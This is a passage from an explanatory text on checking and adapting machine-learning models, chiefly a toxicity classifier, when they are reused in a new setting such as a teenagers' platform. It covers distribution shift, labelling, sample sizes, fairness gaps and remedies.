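The average loss across tasks and four models was 0.349. Prompting the models to reason step by step reduced it from 0.373 to 0.326. The loss fell by about 80% in the two-by-two games but rose by 21% in the ultimatum game, perhaps because the added reasoning left more room for the story's suggestions about fairness to affect the models' answers.

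Total variation counts two predictions as different even if they are only slightly apart, so it can be large when behaviour has shifted only a little. A loss of 0.349 therefore does not mean that the models changed their answers in 35% of cases. The effect looks smaller on another of the study's measures. Adding which story the model had read to a formula that already included the sums of money raised the share of variation the formula could explain by an average of 7.6 percentage points without step-by-step reasoning, and 3.4 points with it.

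The four models were also older and mostly small. DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, had losses of 0.049 to 0.129, but Dong and colleagues tested it only on the lottery, the beauty contest and the two-by-two games. Whether better reasoning would help as much with generosity and trust, where the losses were largest, is still untested.

It is also debatable whether a story should have no influence. A person might reasonably give more to a struggling colleague than to an anonymous player, even for the same payoffs. The study assumes an evaluator who cares only about the payoffs, but someone who cares about the relationship would consider some of the loss good judgment.

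Even with these reservations, the results are a reason not to assume that a test score from one setting will hold in another. When the description of a task changed, a model's earlier choices predicted its new ones well for gambles but poorly for sharing money. The tasks did not include moderation, but deciding whether an insult is friendly also depends on how the model interprets a relationship. If the teenagers' platform tests a model with a prompt about "a gaming forum" and later changes the prompt to describe "a school community", it should run the test again, even if every rule stays the same.

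### What a written policy changes for the teenagers' platform

General-purpose language models improve most clearly on fixed classifiers in handling concept shift. The owner can write a rule that allows insults between friends unless the target objects, and try it the same afternoon without first collecting thousands of labels. Moderators and teenagers can also read the policy's definition of abuse and argue about it. However, as Hartmann and colleagues note, this gives the choice of definition to whoever writes the prompt, and people rarely keep careful records of prompt versions, so an edited policy can distort comparisons over time much as Perspective's retraining did.

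A model can apply a rule about friends only if it can tell who is a friend. The earlier studies of Gen Alpha slang and of remarks that hurt young people in China both suggest that wording alone is often not enough. Unlike Perspective, a language model can also use the preceding messages and a note about who is speaking to whom. But providing this context requires the platform to process more personal information about its young users, including those who are being bullied.

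Giving the model its rules in a prompt does not fix other mismatches. If the model had the old classifier's error rates, the same share of its flags on teenagers would be wrong, because abuse would be just as rare. The policy also cannot ensure that moderators treat appeals equally, and people would still have to decide whether a flag should send a message to a parent.

A platform that uses a general-purpose model can still fall into the trap if it saves money by filtering content with a smaller classifier first. OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to select content in some areas and sends only that content to its reasoning model. If the teenagers' platform used its Twitter classifier as the filter, the polite messages telling a girl that she isn't invited would probably score too low to reach the language model, even if the policy clearly defined exclusion as bullying.

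## How to detect a mismatch

Someone has to find out how the chosen model handles posts from the teenagers' platform, whether the owner licenses the Twitter classifier or writes a policy for a language model. The cheapest checks should come first, because one of them may rule out the classifier before the platform has paid for any labels.

### Model cards and datasheets

The platform can start by comparing the context the model was designed for with its own. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed that developers publish a one- or two-page card with each model. A full card lists the intended uses and users, the uses the developer advises against, the training and test data, and the decision threshold and the reason for choosing it. It also gives error rates, with confidence intervals, for each relevant group and for combinations of groups, such as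 older women.

"Model Cards for Model Reporting" includes an example card for Perspective's toxicity classifier. If the Twitter classifier came with the same card, its owner would learn within minutes that the developer did not intend it for fully automated moderation, so the owner should not suspend an account based on a score alone. The card would also show that the developer's tests covered sexual orientation, gender identity and race but not age. For privacy reasons, the classifier ignores a user's history, so it cannot account for two users having traded friendly insults for months.

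A datasheet documents a dataset. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) lists questions for the dataset's creators. For a dataset of posts, these include what larger collection the sample came from, when people wrote the posts, and how many come from each age group. Gebru and colleagues warn that a datasheet does not prove that the data measure what the creators say they measure.

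These documents are often missing or thin. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, as of October 2022. Fewer than half of the models had a card. Of the 32,111 cards, 74% had a section on training, but only 17% had one on limitations and 15% had one on evaluation. Among the 100 most downloaded models with cards, 39% had a section on limitations and 47% had one on evaluation. The evaluation sections mostly gave overall results without a breakdown by group.

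More recent counts are mixed. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) ran an automated tool on 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads. The tool found a named dataset for 39% of them and filled in only a fifth of the model-card fields on average, though it probably missed some facts that appear only in running text. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) found that about 60% of 100 cards mentioned out-of-scope uses and about 60% mentioned bias, often superficially. Information about use appeared under 97 headings, so a deployer has to read the whole card. *Learning From the Best* (2026) found explicit content on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of 18 popular cards. Popular models tend to have fuller cards, so a platform that licenses a little-known classifier should expect to ask the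 developer directly.

The developer may not know the answers either. Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025) surveyed 135 datasets of hate speech and other abuse in *Web(er) of Hate*. The creators of 78 datasets reported nothing about who the annotators were, and only 33 datasets included the annotators' ages. For 23 datasets, the creators didn't define what the annotators were labelling. Even a complete model card doesn't establish how well the model will work in a new context. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) cites research that found a significant gap between the performance developers claim and the performance in independent deployments.

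### Comparing posts without labels

The platform already has plenty of its own posts, and it can compare them with the tweets before anyone labels them. A common method is to train a second classifier, called a domain classifier, to guess where a post came from:

1. Take 4,000 tweets from the training data and 4,000 teenage posts, and remove giveaways such as the format of usernames.
2. Train the domain classifier on half of each set.
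3. Ask it to sort the other 4,000 posts by origin, and count how many it gets right.

If posts from the original and new contexts are alike, a classifier trained to tell them apart will be right about half the time. *Ensembling Shift Detectors* (2021) describes a binomial test for whether a higher accuracy could be luck. With 4,000 test posts, chance alone rarely produces an accuracy above 51.6%, so 52% would be statistically significant, but it would be of little practical interest. With enough posts, the test can detect even a trivial difference.

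A more useful reading connects accuracy to total variation distance, the measure that Dong and colleagues used for portability loss. When the two sets are the same size,

highest possible accuracy = ½ + ½ × total variation distance

An accuracy of 75% therefore shows that the distance is at least 0.5, apart from sampling error. If the accuracy is 52%, the distance is at least 0.04 but could be larger, because a better domain classifier might have found differences that this one missed.

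The posts that the domain classifier most confidently assigns to the new platform are often more informative than the accuracy. *Failing Loudly* (2018) suggests ranking posts in this way and showing the top ones to a person. If the list is full of exam timetables, the difference is probably harmless. If it is full of insults that no tweet contains, the owner knows which posts to have labelled first. (If the developer will not share the tweets, the platform can ask the developer to run the comparison, or use public tweets from the same period as a rough substitute.)

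*Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) describes a free toolbox of domain classifiers, distance measures and statistical tests. When these methods look only at inputs, they can miss a change in the correct labels. *The Change that Matters in Discourse Parsing* (2022) points out that a large change in inputs may do no harm, while an imperceptible one can do a great deal if the correct labels have changed. "I'm going to kill you" has the same words on both platforms, even if the correct label differs. If every teenage post had an exact copy on Twitter, the domain classifier would score 50%, and the toxicity classifier could still be wrong about every friendly insult.

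Comparing the toxicity classifier's scores on the two sets does not show whether its flags are correct. In the running example, it flags 17% of posts on Twitter and 26.1% of teenagers' posts on the new platform. That increase is a good reason to investigate, but either more abuse or more banter could have caused it. Even if the classifier had flagged 17% of posts on both platforms, its flags on the new one could still have been wrong.

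Detection also has a theoretical limit. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (2023) studies algorithms that receive labelled old data and unlabelled new data, and that may refuse to produce a classifier if they detect a shift. The guarantees assume that a single classifier could do well on both the old and new data. Insults between friends can break that assumption, and checking it requires labels for the new data.

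### Labels from the people who use the platform

The platform next has two teams label a random sample of posts. One team consists of young people who use the platform, and they see the surrounding conversation. The other team follows Twitter's original guidelines. Suppose the young team judges 980 of 1,000 teenage posts harmless, and the classifier has flagged 245 of those 980. If the second team labels 180 of the 245 toxic, then on those 180 the classifier is correctly applying a standard that does not fit the new platform, which is concept shift. Both teams consider the other 65 harmless, so the classifier is wrong about them even by Twitter's standard, perhaps because its training data did not include the slang.

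Who labels the posts affects the result. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) cites research in which women were more likely than men to label a post about gender as sexist, and other research in which experts and crowdworkers had similar biases. Hiring experienced moderators is therefore no substitute for asking the platform's users. The platform should also keep each person's label. Wang and colleagues found that 48 of the datasets settled disagreements by simple majority vote and that nine discarded the disputed cases. If five teenagers split three to two on a post, its sender and target may disagree about it too, and the owner needs to know how common such posts are.

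Asking teenagers to read abuse could also harm them. Only nine of the papers that Wang and colleagues reviewed discussed the well-being of annotators, participants and researchers. Some of those projects let annotators stop at any time or offered mental health support. A platform that recruits minors should do at least as much and get their parents' consent.

Even when labels agree, toxicity may be the wrong construct. Fairlearn's guide describes several checks on construct validity, which is whether a measurement captures the idea it is supposed to capture. One check is whether the scores correlate with other accepted measures of the same thing. If the platform bought the classifier to reduce bullying, high scores should be more common in conversations that end with one user blocking another. If the scores mostly track swearing, the classifier is measuring something other than bullying.

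Some mismatches can be found only by talking to people. *Qualitative Analysis for Human Centered AI* (Papakyriakopoulos, Watkins and colleagues, 2021) recommends interviewing the people a system affects, before or after launch. One of its examples is Uber's use of face checks to verify drivers, which wrongly deactivated the accounts of transgender drivers. Researchers discovered this through interviews and similar work after launch. Drivers also described pulling over in dangerous traffic or stopping in dark car parks to take the photograph, dangers that error rates for face recognition would not have revealed. On the teenagers' platform, a few interviews might show that a message to a parent about swearing can reveal whom their child is dating.

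### How many posts to label

The labels also allow the platform to measure error rates for each group. For a random sample, a rate that is really p has a 95% margin of error d when

number of posts = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

For a false positive rate near 10% and a margin of 3 percentage points, that is 3.84 × 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.03², or about 384 posts. The platform needs that many harmless posts for each group. Estimating the true positive rate takes far more labelling, because toxic posts are rare among the teenagers:

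| Rate for teenagers | Margin | Labelled posts needed | Random posts to find them (2% toxic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate near 10% | 3 points | 384 harmless | 392 |
| False positive rate near 25% | 3 points | 800 harmless | 816 |
| True positive rate near 80% | 10 points | 61 toxic | 3,050 |
| True positive rate near 80% | 5 points | 246 toxic | 12,300 |

When toxic posts are rare, measuring how many of them a classifier misses takes many more labeled posts than measuring how often it flags harmless ones. A platform with a small budget could label 400 random posts from each group and learn roughly how often the classifier wrongly flags that group's posts. But the 400 posts from teenagers would contain only about eight toxic ones, far too few to estimate the share the classifier misses.

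A comparison between groups is less precise than either figure alone. If adults and teenagers each have a false positive rate of 10% with a margin of 3 points, the margin on the difference is about 4.2 points. These margins are valid only if the posts are a random sample from the whole platform. Labelling every post from three busy chat rooms would give good estimates for those rooms but much less information about the others.

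Targeted sampling reduces the cost of finding toxic posts. Suppose the platform has 100,000 teenage posts from one month, of which 2,000 are toxic. It sets aside 10,000 suspect posts, which users reported, which contain words on a list from the young labellers, or which another classifier scored highly. These turn out to include most of the abuse. The platform labels one in five suspect posts and one in thirty of the rest:

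| | Posts labelled | Toxic | Toxic and flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect posts (1 in 5) | 2,000 | 376 | 314 |
| All other posts (1 in 30) | 3,000 | 4 | 1 |

The raw totals would be misleading. They put the share of toxic posts at 7.6%, nearly four times the true figure, and the true positive rate at 315/380, or 83%. To correct this, the platform counts each labelled post as many times as the number of posts it represents:

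true positive rate = (5 × 314 + 30 × 1) / (5 × 376 + 30 × 4) = 1,600 / 2,000 = 80%

Labeling 5,000 posts gives a margin of a little over 5 points, close to what 12,300 randomly chosen posts would give. If three people label each post and each spends 30 seconds on it, the work takes 125 hours instead of more than 300.

The 3,000 unsuspicious posts matter even though only four of them are toxic. Those four represent 120 toxic posts, most of which the classifier misses, and the polite messages that exclude someone are most likely to be among them. The estimate is also sensitive to how many such posts the sample happens to contain. If it had contained eight, two of them flagged, the result would have been 77%. Wang and colleagues found that the creators of 73 datasets chose posts by searching for keywords. A deployer who tests a classifier on such a dataset has, in effect, only the suspect posts,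 and cannot make the correction.

### Missing group data

This assumes the platform knows which group each author belongs to. It may have birth dates, some of which users will have made up, but it probably has no record of dialect or ethnicity. Mitchell and colleagues recommend using groups that people have chosen for themselves, or stating clearly that someone else assigned them. They also advise consulting privacy and legal experts about which groups a developer may responsibly infer.

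The platform could ask volunteers about their background and use the answers only for this test. Volunteers may differ from other users, though, and testing a small group requires sampling many posts. If speakers of a minority dialect write 5% of teenage posts, finding 384 harmless ones takes about 7,800 random posts. Where people will not or should not reveal their group, the platform can instead look for words associated with false flags, as the auditors at Twitter did. This method can identify a reclaimed slur that leads to false flags, but it cannot measure how much more often the classifier wrongly flags people who use the slur.

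Privacy also conflicts with accuracy during labelling, because the young team reads whole conversations. Labelling 400 conversations carefully, with names removed, may be better than labelling 5,000.

### When a gap justifies action

Suppose the platform labels 384 harmless posts from each group and finds a false positive rate of 25% for teenagers and 10% for adults. The gap is 15 points, with a margin of error of about 5, so it is almost certainly real. Suppose it also finds that the classifier catches 70% of teenagers' toxic posts and 80% of adults', but the figure for teenagers is based on only 20 posts. The margin of error on that figure is about 20 points, so the 10-point gap could easily be due to chance.

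*What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?* (Fan and Wang, 2026) proposes a rule for telling such cases apart. The rule uses the size of the gap, the probability that the true gap is large enough to matter, the width of the confidence interval, and the number of relevant cases in the smaller group to recommend correcting the model, collecting more data, monitoring, or doing nothing. It would probably recommend correction for the first gap above and more data for the second.

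In their simulations, acting on the observed gap alone raised a false alarm in 37% of the cases where no action was needed and missed 16% of the real problems. Their rule reduced these figures to 4% and 5%. In 38 audits of standard benchmark datasets, acting on the gap alone would have meant correcting the model in 32. Of those 32, their rule recommended correction in eight, collecting more data in 20, and monitoring in four.

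The benchmark result shows that much published evidence of unfairness is statistically weak, but not that the 24 models were fair, since nobody knows the right answer for those audits. The rule also did badly in simulations where serious bias was very rare, because it required waiting too long for evidence. Fan and Wang suggest targeted sampling or precaution in such cases.

Collecting more data before launch only delays the classifier, but once it is in use, the teenagers continue to bear any harm it does while the data is collected. A deployer can therefore reasonably demand stronger evidence that the classifier is safe before switching it on than a critic would need to get it switched off.

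### Tracing a drop to its cause

Once the platform has labels from both places, it can also ask how much of a drop in performance comes from each kind of shift. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) does this by constructing a shared mix of inputs, of kinds that occur in both places. Applied to the running example, the overall error rate might change as follows (the two middle figures are invented):

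- tweets, with Twitter's labels: 11%
- the shared mix, with Twitter's labels: 13%
- the shared mix, with the teenagers' labels: 21%
- teenage posts, with the teenagers' labels: 24.9%

The first and last steps change only the mix of posts and together account for 5.9 points of the drop. The middle step changes only the labels and accounts for 8 points, so more than half of the drop comes from a change in P(Y | X). Label shift also changes P(Y | X) and could explain some of those 8 points. The double labelling described earlier can help to distinguish label shift from a change in the labelling standard.

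Other methods address narrower questions. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) first tests whether performance has changed greatly in any subgroup, and then which shift could explain the change, so it can detect a bad result for one group even when the average is good. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (Lyu, Turcan and Wilder, 2025) looks for the few variables whose relation to the label has changed. This method needs only a small sample from the new setting, but it works on tables of data, so the platform would have to turn each post into variables, such as whether it contains a swear word and whether the two users are friends.

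*Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) divides a change in performance among the parts of a causal diagram supplied by the analyst. If only P(Y | X) has changed, but the diagram allows for changes only in P(Y) and P(X | Y), the method will wrongly attribute the change in performance to those. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026), written for credit scoring, tests for a change in the make-up of the population, then for covariate shift, and interprets the remainder as concept shift, though it could equally include the effects of careless labelling. Real shifts are almost always an unknown mixture of types, according to *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023), so these results are best used to decide what to investigate next.

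### A silent trial

The next step is a silent trial on the live platform. The classifier scores every post as it arrives, and the platform stores the scores, but nobody sees or acts on them. Labellers then judge a sample of the posts without knowing the scores. This can expose faults that tests on old posts miss, such as software that strips out emojis before the classifier reads a message.

The trial also shows how many posts moderators would have to review. If teenagers write 50,000 posts a day, the classifier will flag about 13,000, including 800 that are toxic. A team that can review only 2,000 posts a day would learn before launch that the 0.8 threshold is unworkable. The platform should decide in advance what labellers do if they find a credible threat of suicide, because nobody should keep quiet about one for the sake of the trial.

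Silent trials are an established idea in medicine. In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) argue against the usual practice of testing a model on data from one or a few other institutions and then treating it as safe everywhere. Researchers often choose those datasets because they are available, and the results cannot show how staff at another hospital will respond to the output. They say that if a model for predicting readmissions worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, that result would need explaining, given how much patients and care differ. They propose that each hospital test a model on its own past records, run it silently, and repeat the test at intervals after launch.

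Their article is a two-page argument, but the sepsis model's varying results at different hospitals support it. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) argue similarly in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* that patients and measurement procedures vary between places and change over time. But "replaced" goes too far, because a hospital with ten products to choose from cannot test them all, and it can use results from other hospitals to choose which two to try. *From bedside to bench* still treats external validation as essential for any tool meant for use outside the place where it was developed, while accepting that no tool is ever fully validated. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* takes a sensible middle position, basing the amount of testing on how widely an institution plans to use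 the model and the consequences of a wrong prediction.

Youssef and colleagues also claim that local validation can assess usefulness and fairness robustly. The silent phase alone cannot do this, because no moderator has responded to a flag and no teenager has lost an account. The platform can observe those effects only in a small live trial, perhaps one where flags go to a moderator and carry no automatic penalty.

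### Monitoring and appeals

After launch, the platform should keep labelling a random sample of posts. With 400 teenage posts a month and a false positive rate near 25%, it can detect only changes of at least about six percentage points between months, or about three and a half between quarters. Between these comparisons, it can track two cheaper signals: the daily flag rate, and how well a domain classifier trained each month tells new posts from old ones. A sudden change in either is a reason to label more posts immediately. The platform should also retest after adopting a new version of the classifier, a new threshold or a harsher penalty, even if the posts haven't changed.

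Validation becomes harder once the classifier is acting on posts. Users learn which words it flags and spell them differently. If the platform removes a post within seconds, nobody replies to it, so labellers have no reply to show whether the target took it as a joke. Moderators who see a score of 0.95 may be more likely to call a post toxic, so the people who label the test sample should still not see the scores.

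Appeals provide details that a random sample lacks, because the person who wrote the post can explain what it meant, but they are a bad measure of how errors are distributed. Suppose adults appeal half of their wrongful flags and teenagers appeal a tenth. Per 1,000 posts, the adults' 90 wrongful flags produce 45 appeals, while the teenagers' 245 produce about 25. An owner who counted appeals would conclude that the classifier treats adults worse. The platform can have moderators review a random sample of the flags that nobody appealed, and ask some of the teenagers why they did not appeal.

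## Adapting a model to a new context, or declining to reuse it

Once the platform knows how the classifier makes errors among teenagers, it can try to correct them. The correction has to fit the cause, because a correction for one kind of shift can do harm under another.

| What has changed | Remedy | What it requires | If the diagnosis is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix of posts (covariate shift) | Reweight the tweets and retrain | Labelled tweets, unlabelled local posts | Outdated labels gain influence |
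| Base rate (label shift) | Recalibrate the scores | Error rates on Twitter, unlabelled local posts | Banter passes for a rise in abuse |
| Cost of each error | Move the threshold | A decision about costs, local labels to check the result | The classifier misses more abuse |
| Correct labels (concept shift) | Fine-tune on local labels | Hundreds or thousands of local labels | The platform pays for labels it did not need |
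| Purpose | Redefine the target | A new definition and new labels | The platform builds a model it did not need |

### Reweighting the tweets

Reweighting gives each tweet a weight equal to how common such posts are among the teenagers divided by how common they are on Twitter. In the running example, harmless banter makes up about 9% of tweets and 39% of the teenagers' posts, so each banter tweet gets a weight of about 4.4 when the developer retrains the classifier. Retraining can help if the classifier misjudged banter only because it had seen little of it.

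A domain classifier trained on equal numbers of posts from the two platforms can supply the weights without anyone having to label new posts. If it gives a post a probability c of coming from the new platform, the post's weight is w = c / (1 − c).

Very uneven weights reduce the effective sample size, which is commonly estimated as the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Suppose 100 of 10,000 tweets sound like teenagers wrote them and get a weight of 50, while the other 9,900 get about 0.5. The effective sample size is then about 400, and the new classifier would depend heavily on the labels on those 100 tweets. If Twitter's annotators marked friendly insults as toxic, reweighting gives that judgment more than four times its old influence.

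### Correcting scores for a new base rate

Asiaee and Aryan propose a procedure for label shift within groups. It uses labelled tweets, unlabelled posts from the new platform, and each author's group.

1. Calibrate the scores on Twitter, so that within each group 80% of posts with a score of 0.8 are toxic. The running classifier needs this step. If its scores were accurate probabilities, at least 80% of the tweets it flags would be toxic, and only 47% are.
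2. Estimate each group's new base rate π. Label shift leaves the error rates alone, so π = (flag rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR). If the classifier flags 11.4% of teenagers' posts, π = (0.114 − 0.1) / (0.8 − 0.1) = 2%.
3. Replace each score p with w₁p / (w₁p + w₀(1 − p)), where w₁ is the new share of toxic posts divided by the old share, and w₀ is the same ratio for harmless posts. For the teenagers w₁ = 0.02 / 0.10 = 0.2 and w₀ = 0.98 / 0.90 = 1.09, so a score of 0.8 becomes 0.42.
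4. Choose a flag rate and find the threshold that produces it in each group. Repeat this for other flag rates, and keep the one with the lowest estimated error among those where the groups' flag rates nearly match.

The fourth step enforces demographic parity, which would be an odd aim on a platform where teenagers' posts are toxic one-fifth as often as adults'. The owner can stop after the third step and apply the threshold of 0.8 to the corrected scores, which is equivalent to requiring an uncorrected score of about 0.96.

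In a simulation where two groups swapped base rates of 30% and 50%, the full procedure cut the demographic parity gap from 0.106 to 0.020 and lowered accuracy by about two percentage points. Most of that improvement came from setting thresholds to equalise flag rates, which reduced the gap to 0.023 even on uncorrected scores. But the equalized odds gap rose from 0.029 to about 0.15. About 500 unlabelled cases per group were enough to bring the demographic parity gap below 0.05.

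But the procedure gives badly wrong results if the shift is of another kind. When friendly insults raise the teenagers' flag rate to 26.1%, the second step gives a base rate of (0.261 − 0.1) / 0.7 = 23%, but the true rate is still 2%. The third step then raises a score of 0.8 to 0.91, and a post with an original score of only 0.60 now reaches the threshold. A correction meant to protect teenagers would flag even more of their jokes. Labelling 400 random posts would expose the mistake, because about eight would be toxic rather than the 92 that the estimate implies.

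### Raising the threshold

The owner could raise the threshold for teenagers' posts. Suppose moving it from 0.8 to 0.9 cuts their false positive rate from 0.25 to 0.10 and their true positive rate from 0.80 to 0.55. The table shows the result for 1,000 teenage posts, beside an invented result for a classifier retrained on local labels.

| | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 0.9 | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
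| Harmless posts flagged, of 980 | 245 | 98 | 20 |
| Toxic posts flagged, of 20 | 16 | 11 | 15 |
| Toxic posts missed | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| Precision | 6% | 10% | 43% |

The higher threshold keeps 147 harmless posts from being flagged, but nine in ten flags are still wrong. Although adults and teenagers now have the same false positive rate, the classifier now catches only 55% of teenagers' abusive posts, compared with 80% of adults'. If teenagers mostly abuse other teenagers, they also lose the most protection.

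With 49 harmless posts for every toxic one, the true positive rate would have to be 49 times the false positive rate for half the flags to be correct. The new threshold raises the ratio of the two rates from 3.2 to 5.5. A higher threshold might improve precision, but it would miss even more abuse.

The underlying problem is the order of the scores. If a friendly insult and a real threat both score 0.93, every threshold flags both or neither. Recalibrating the teenagers' scores has the same limit, because it doesn't change their order. To separate the two posts, the classifier has to learn from new labels, made by people who can tell such posts apart. Moving the threshold is the right fix when the ranking is good and only the consequences of a flag have changed, for example when a flag starts sending a message to a parent.

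### New labels or a new target

Fine-tuning continues the classifier's training on local labels. The platform can start with the 5,000 posts that its young team labelled for the earlier test, as long as it sets aside a random sample to test the new version. On British Twitter, 125 tweets from a new group were enough for a noticeable improvement, but the platform and the definition of abuse stayed the same. Adapting to teenagers' posts may need more. Fillies and Paschke's classifier for youth language shows that the approach is feasible.

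The platform oversampled suspicious posts for labelling, so 7.6% of the labelled posts are toxic, compared with 2% of all teenage posts. A classifier trained on the unweighted posts will probably give scores that are too high. The developer can weight the suspicious posts by 5 and the others by 30, as in the estimate of the true positive rate, or correct the scores afterwards.

Fine-tuning can still fail if the labellers misunderstand the posts, or if the text lacks information they used to choose the labels. For phrases such as "let him cook", the developer has to supply the preceding messages along with the labels. If the base rate were the only thing that had changed, the platform could have corrected for it using unlabelled posts, without the 125 hours of labelling.

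Fine-tuning on toxicity labels doesn't help when the platform's goal is to stop bullying. The owner has to decide, preferably with some teenagers, what counts as bullying, and then have people label whole conversations by that definition, because one message telling a girl she isn't invited may be harmless but the sixth from the same group is not. The old toxicity score can be one input to the new model. Predicting which conversations end with one user blocking another would take less work, but a girl who fears losing her last friends may not block anyone, so the model would learn to miss cases like hers.

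### When the vendor controls the model

A licence may prohibit retraining. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) examined what an institution can still do in that case. They worked with records from an Ontario college that uses a vendor's platform to predict which new students will complete their programmes. They could not run their tests on the vendor's model, so they built a stand-in, treated it as closed, and applied six published fairness corrections from outside. They measured the effects on 42,138 student records.

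The corrections moved errors from one group to another without consistently reducing them. Two favoured groups that were already better off, because the researchers' versions used a group's size to decide whether it was disadvantaged. McConvey and colleagues use the term "fairness theatre" for a dashboard whose fairness measures converge while the errors affecting students stay the same or get worse. The study covered one college and used a stand-in model, so it can't show how often this happens. But corrections made outside a model have to work mainly with the scores they receive, so they can do little if those scores rank students badly.

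*FairSelect* (2026) tested corrections on synthetic and clinical data. It found that combining several usually improved fairness more than using one, but that the corrections' effects depended heavily on context. A deployer therefore has to check the errors in each group after every correction, as well as the measure the correction was meant to improve.

### Training a model to survive the move

Developers can also try to make a model robust before it is used in a new context. In domain generalisation, they train it on labelled data from several settings, called domains, and hope it will work in a domain it was not trained on. Many methods look for invariant features, whose relation to the label is the same in every domain. For example, a cough may indicate pneumonia in any hospital, while the image characteristics of a portable X-ray machine may indicate it only in some hospitals.

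*Causality Guided Disentanglement for Cross-Platform Hate Speech Detection* (Sheth, Moraffah and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to social media, where hate speech is more often about gender on YouTube and Reddit and more often about race on Twitter and Gab. The model splits its internal representation of a post into a part that predicts the targeted group and a part that predicts whether the post is hateful, and uses only the second part to judge hatefulness. It outperformed earlier detectors in tests on four platforms. The design assumes that what makes a post hateful is the same everywhere, which can fail for insults between friends.

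Ordinary training pools all the data and minimises the average error, a method known as empirical risk minimisation. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) gives a simple example of how this can go wrong. One model has an error rate of 30% in every domain, while another makes no errors in half the domains and is wrong 50% of the time in the other half. Ordinary training picks the second because its average error is only 25%, even though it may do no better than chance in half the domains.

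Ordinary training has been hard to beat. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) compared it with specialised algorithms under equal conditions, and none was better by a significant margin. *WILDS* (2020) assembled datasets with real shifts, but chose ones on which ordinary models did much worse after the shift, so it does not indicate how common such drops are.

*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* extended the comparison to tabular data, testing 19 methods on 15 tasks. No method consistently beat standard tree-based models. The robust methods narrowed the gap between old and new settings, but mainly by doing worse in the old one, which doesn't help a deployer. Methods designed for label shift often lowered accuracy in both settings. The drop in accuracy for a strong ordinary model ranged from about 1 percentage point, for predicting income in another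 region, to 34 points, for predicting whether pupils at another school would answer their next question correctly.

More recent work has mostly confirmed the pattern. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) calls the success of ordinary training a "persistent puzzle" and cites a better-tuned version that beat all recent specialised methods on the 2020 benchmark. In the largest new comparison, *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), Dong, Li and colleagues trained 7,402 networks on tasks that combine inputs such as video and sound. The table compares the models' accuracy in a setting they had not seen with that of a model trained on data from that setting.

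| Task | Ordinary training | Best specialised method | Trained in the new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising actions in kitchens | 63.0% | 68.1% | 74.5% |
| Diagnosing faults in motors | 69.9% | 78.2% | 99.9% |
| Judging sentiment | 65.6% | 66.6% | 75.2% |

The paper describes the gains from specialised methods as marginal. That is fair for sentiment, but an eight-point gain on motor faults could matter a great deal to a factory. It is hard to know which method to choose, since one that did very well on kitchens came last on motors. On all three tasks, data from the new setting helped more than any specialised method.

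Robust training can make a much bigger difference to the worst-served group. In an experiment on the Adult income data, *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) changed the mix of education levels between training and testing. Accuracy for the worst-served group was 8% with ordinary training and 56% with a method that concentrates on the group with the highest error. The comparison overstates the benefit of the robust method, though, because the ordinary model was a weak baseline. It was right only 55% of the time overall, while predicting a low income for everyone is right about three times in four on the standard version of this task.

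### Whether robustness preserves fairness

A model can stay accurate in a new context and still become unfair. *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* found that chest X-ray models that were more accurate at the original hospital were generally more accurate elsewhere too, but fairness was less predictable. In five of 16 combinations of disease and patient grouping, the models that were fairer at the original hospital tended to be less fair elsewhere. One model trained at Stanford wrongly classified sick women and men as healthy at almost the same rate. On images from Boston, that rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men.

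Since the models with the least demographic information kept their fairness best in that study, removing such information may look like the answer. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, dispute that conclusion. They distinguish two aims:

- Marginal invariance makes a model's internal representations look the same, overall, for every group. It guarantees demographic parity.
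- Class-conditional invariance makes them look the same among true cases, and separately among non-cases. It guarantees equalized odds, and the guarantee survives a change in base rates within groups.

Demographic parity causes errors when base rates differ. If 10% of adults' posts and 2% of teenagers' posts are toxic, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 8 percentage points for any classifier that satisfies demographic parity.

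Parikh and colleagues tested marginal and class-conditional invariance on five tabular datasets and two chest X-ray tasks, sometimes after removing positive examples to widen the difference in base rates. On the Adult data, ordinary training produced an equalized odds gap of 0.28. Marginal invariance increased it to 0.40, while class-conditional invariance reduced it to 0.08 with only a small loss in AUC. But on data about crime in American communities, class-conditional invariance widened the gap from 0.20 to 0.28. It can also hide real differences, for instance if one group's patients are more severely ill.

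The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Parikh and colleagues found that most well-known methods fail to remove demographic information accurately, so the earlier benefit may have come from removing only some of it. They also did not move their models to new hospitals, where a shortcut based on age or sex can do the most damage.

Methods that combine fairness and robustness have not solved the problem either. *Face4FairShifts* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested six of them on 100,000 faces in photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. The models predicted whether a person was elderly in a style of picture they had not been trained on. Every method left an equalized odds gap of 0.13 to 0.15 between women and men.

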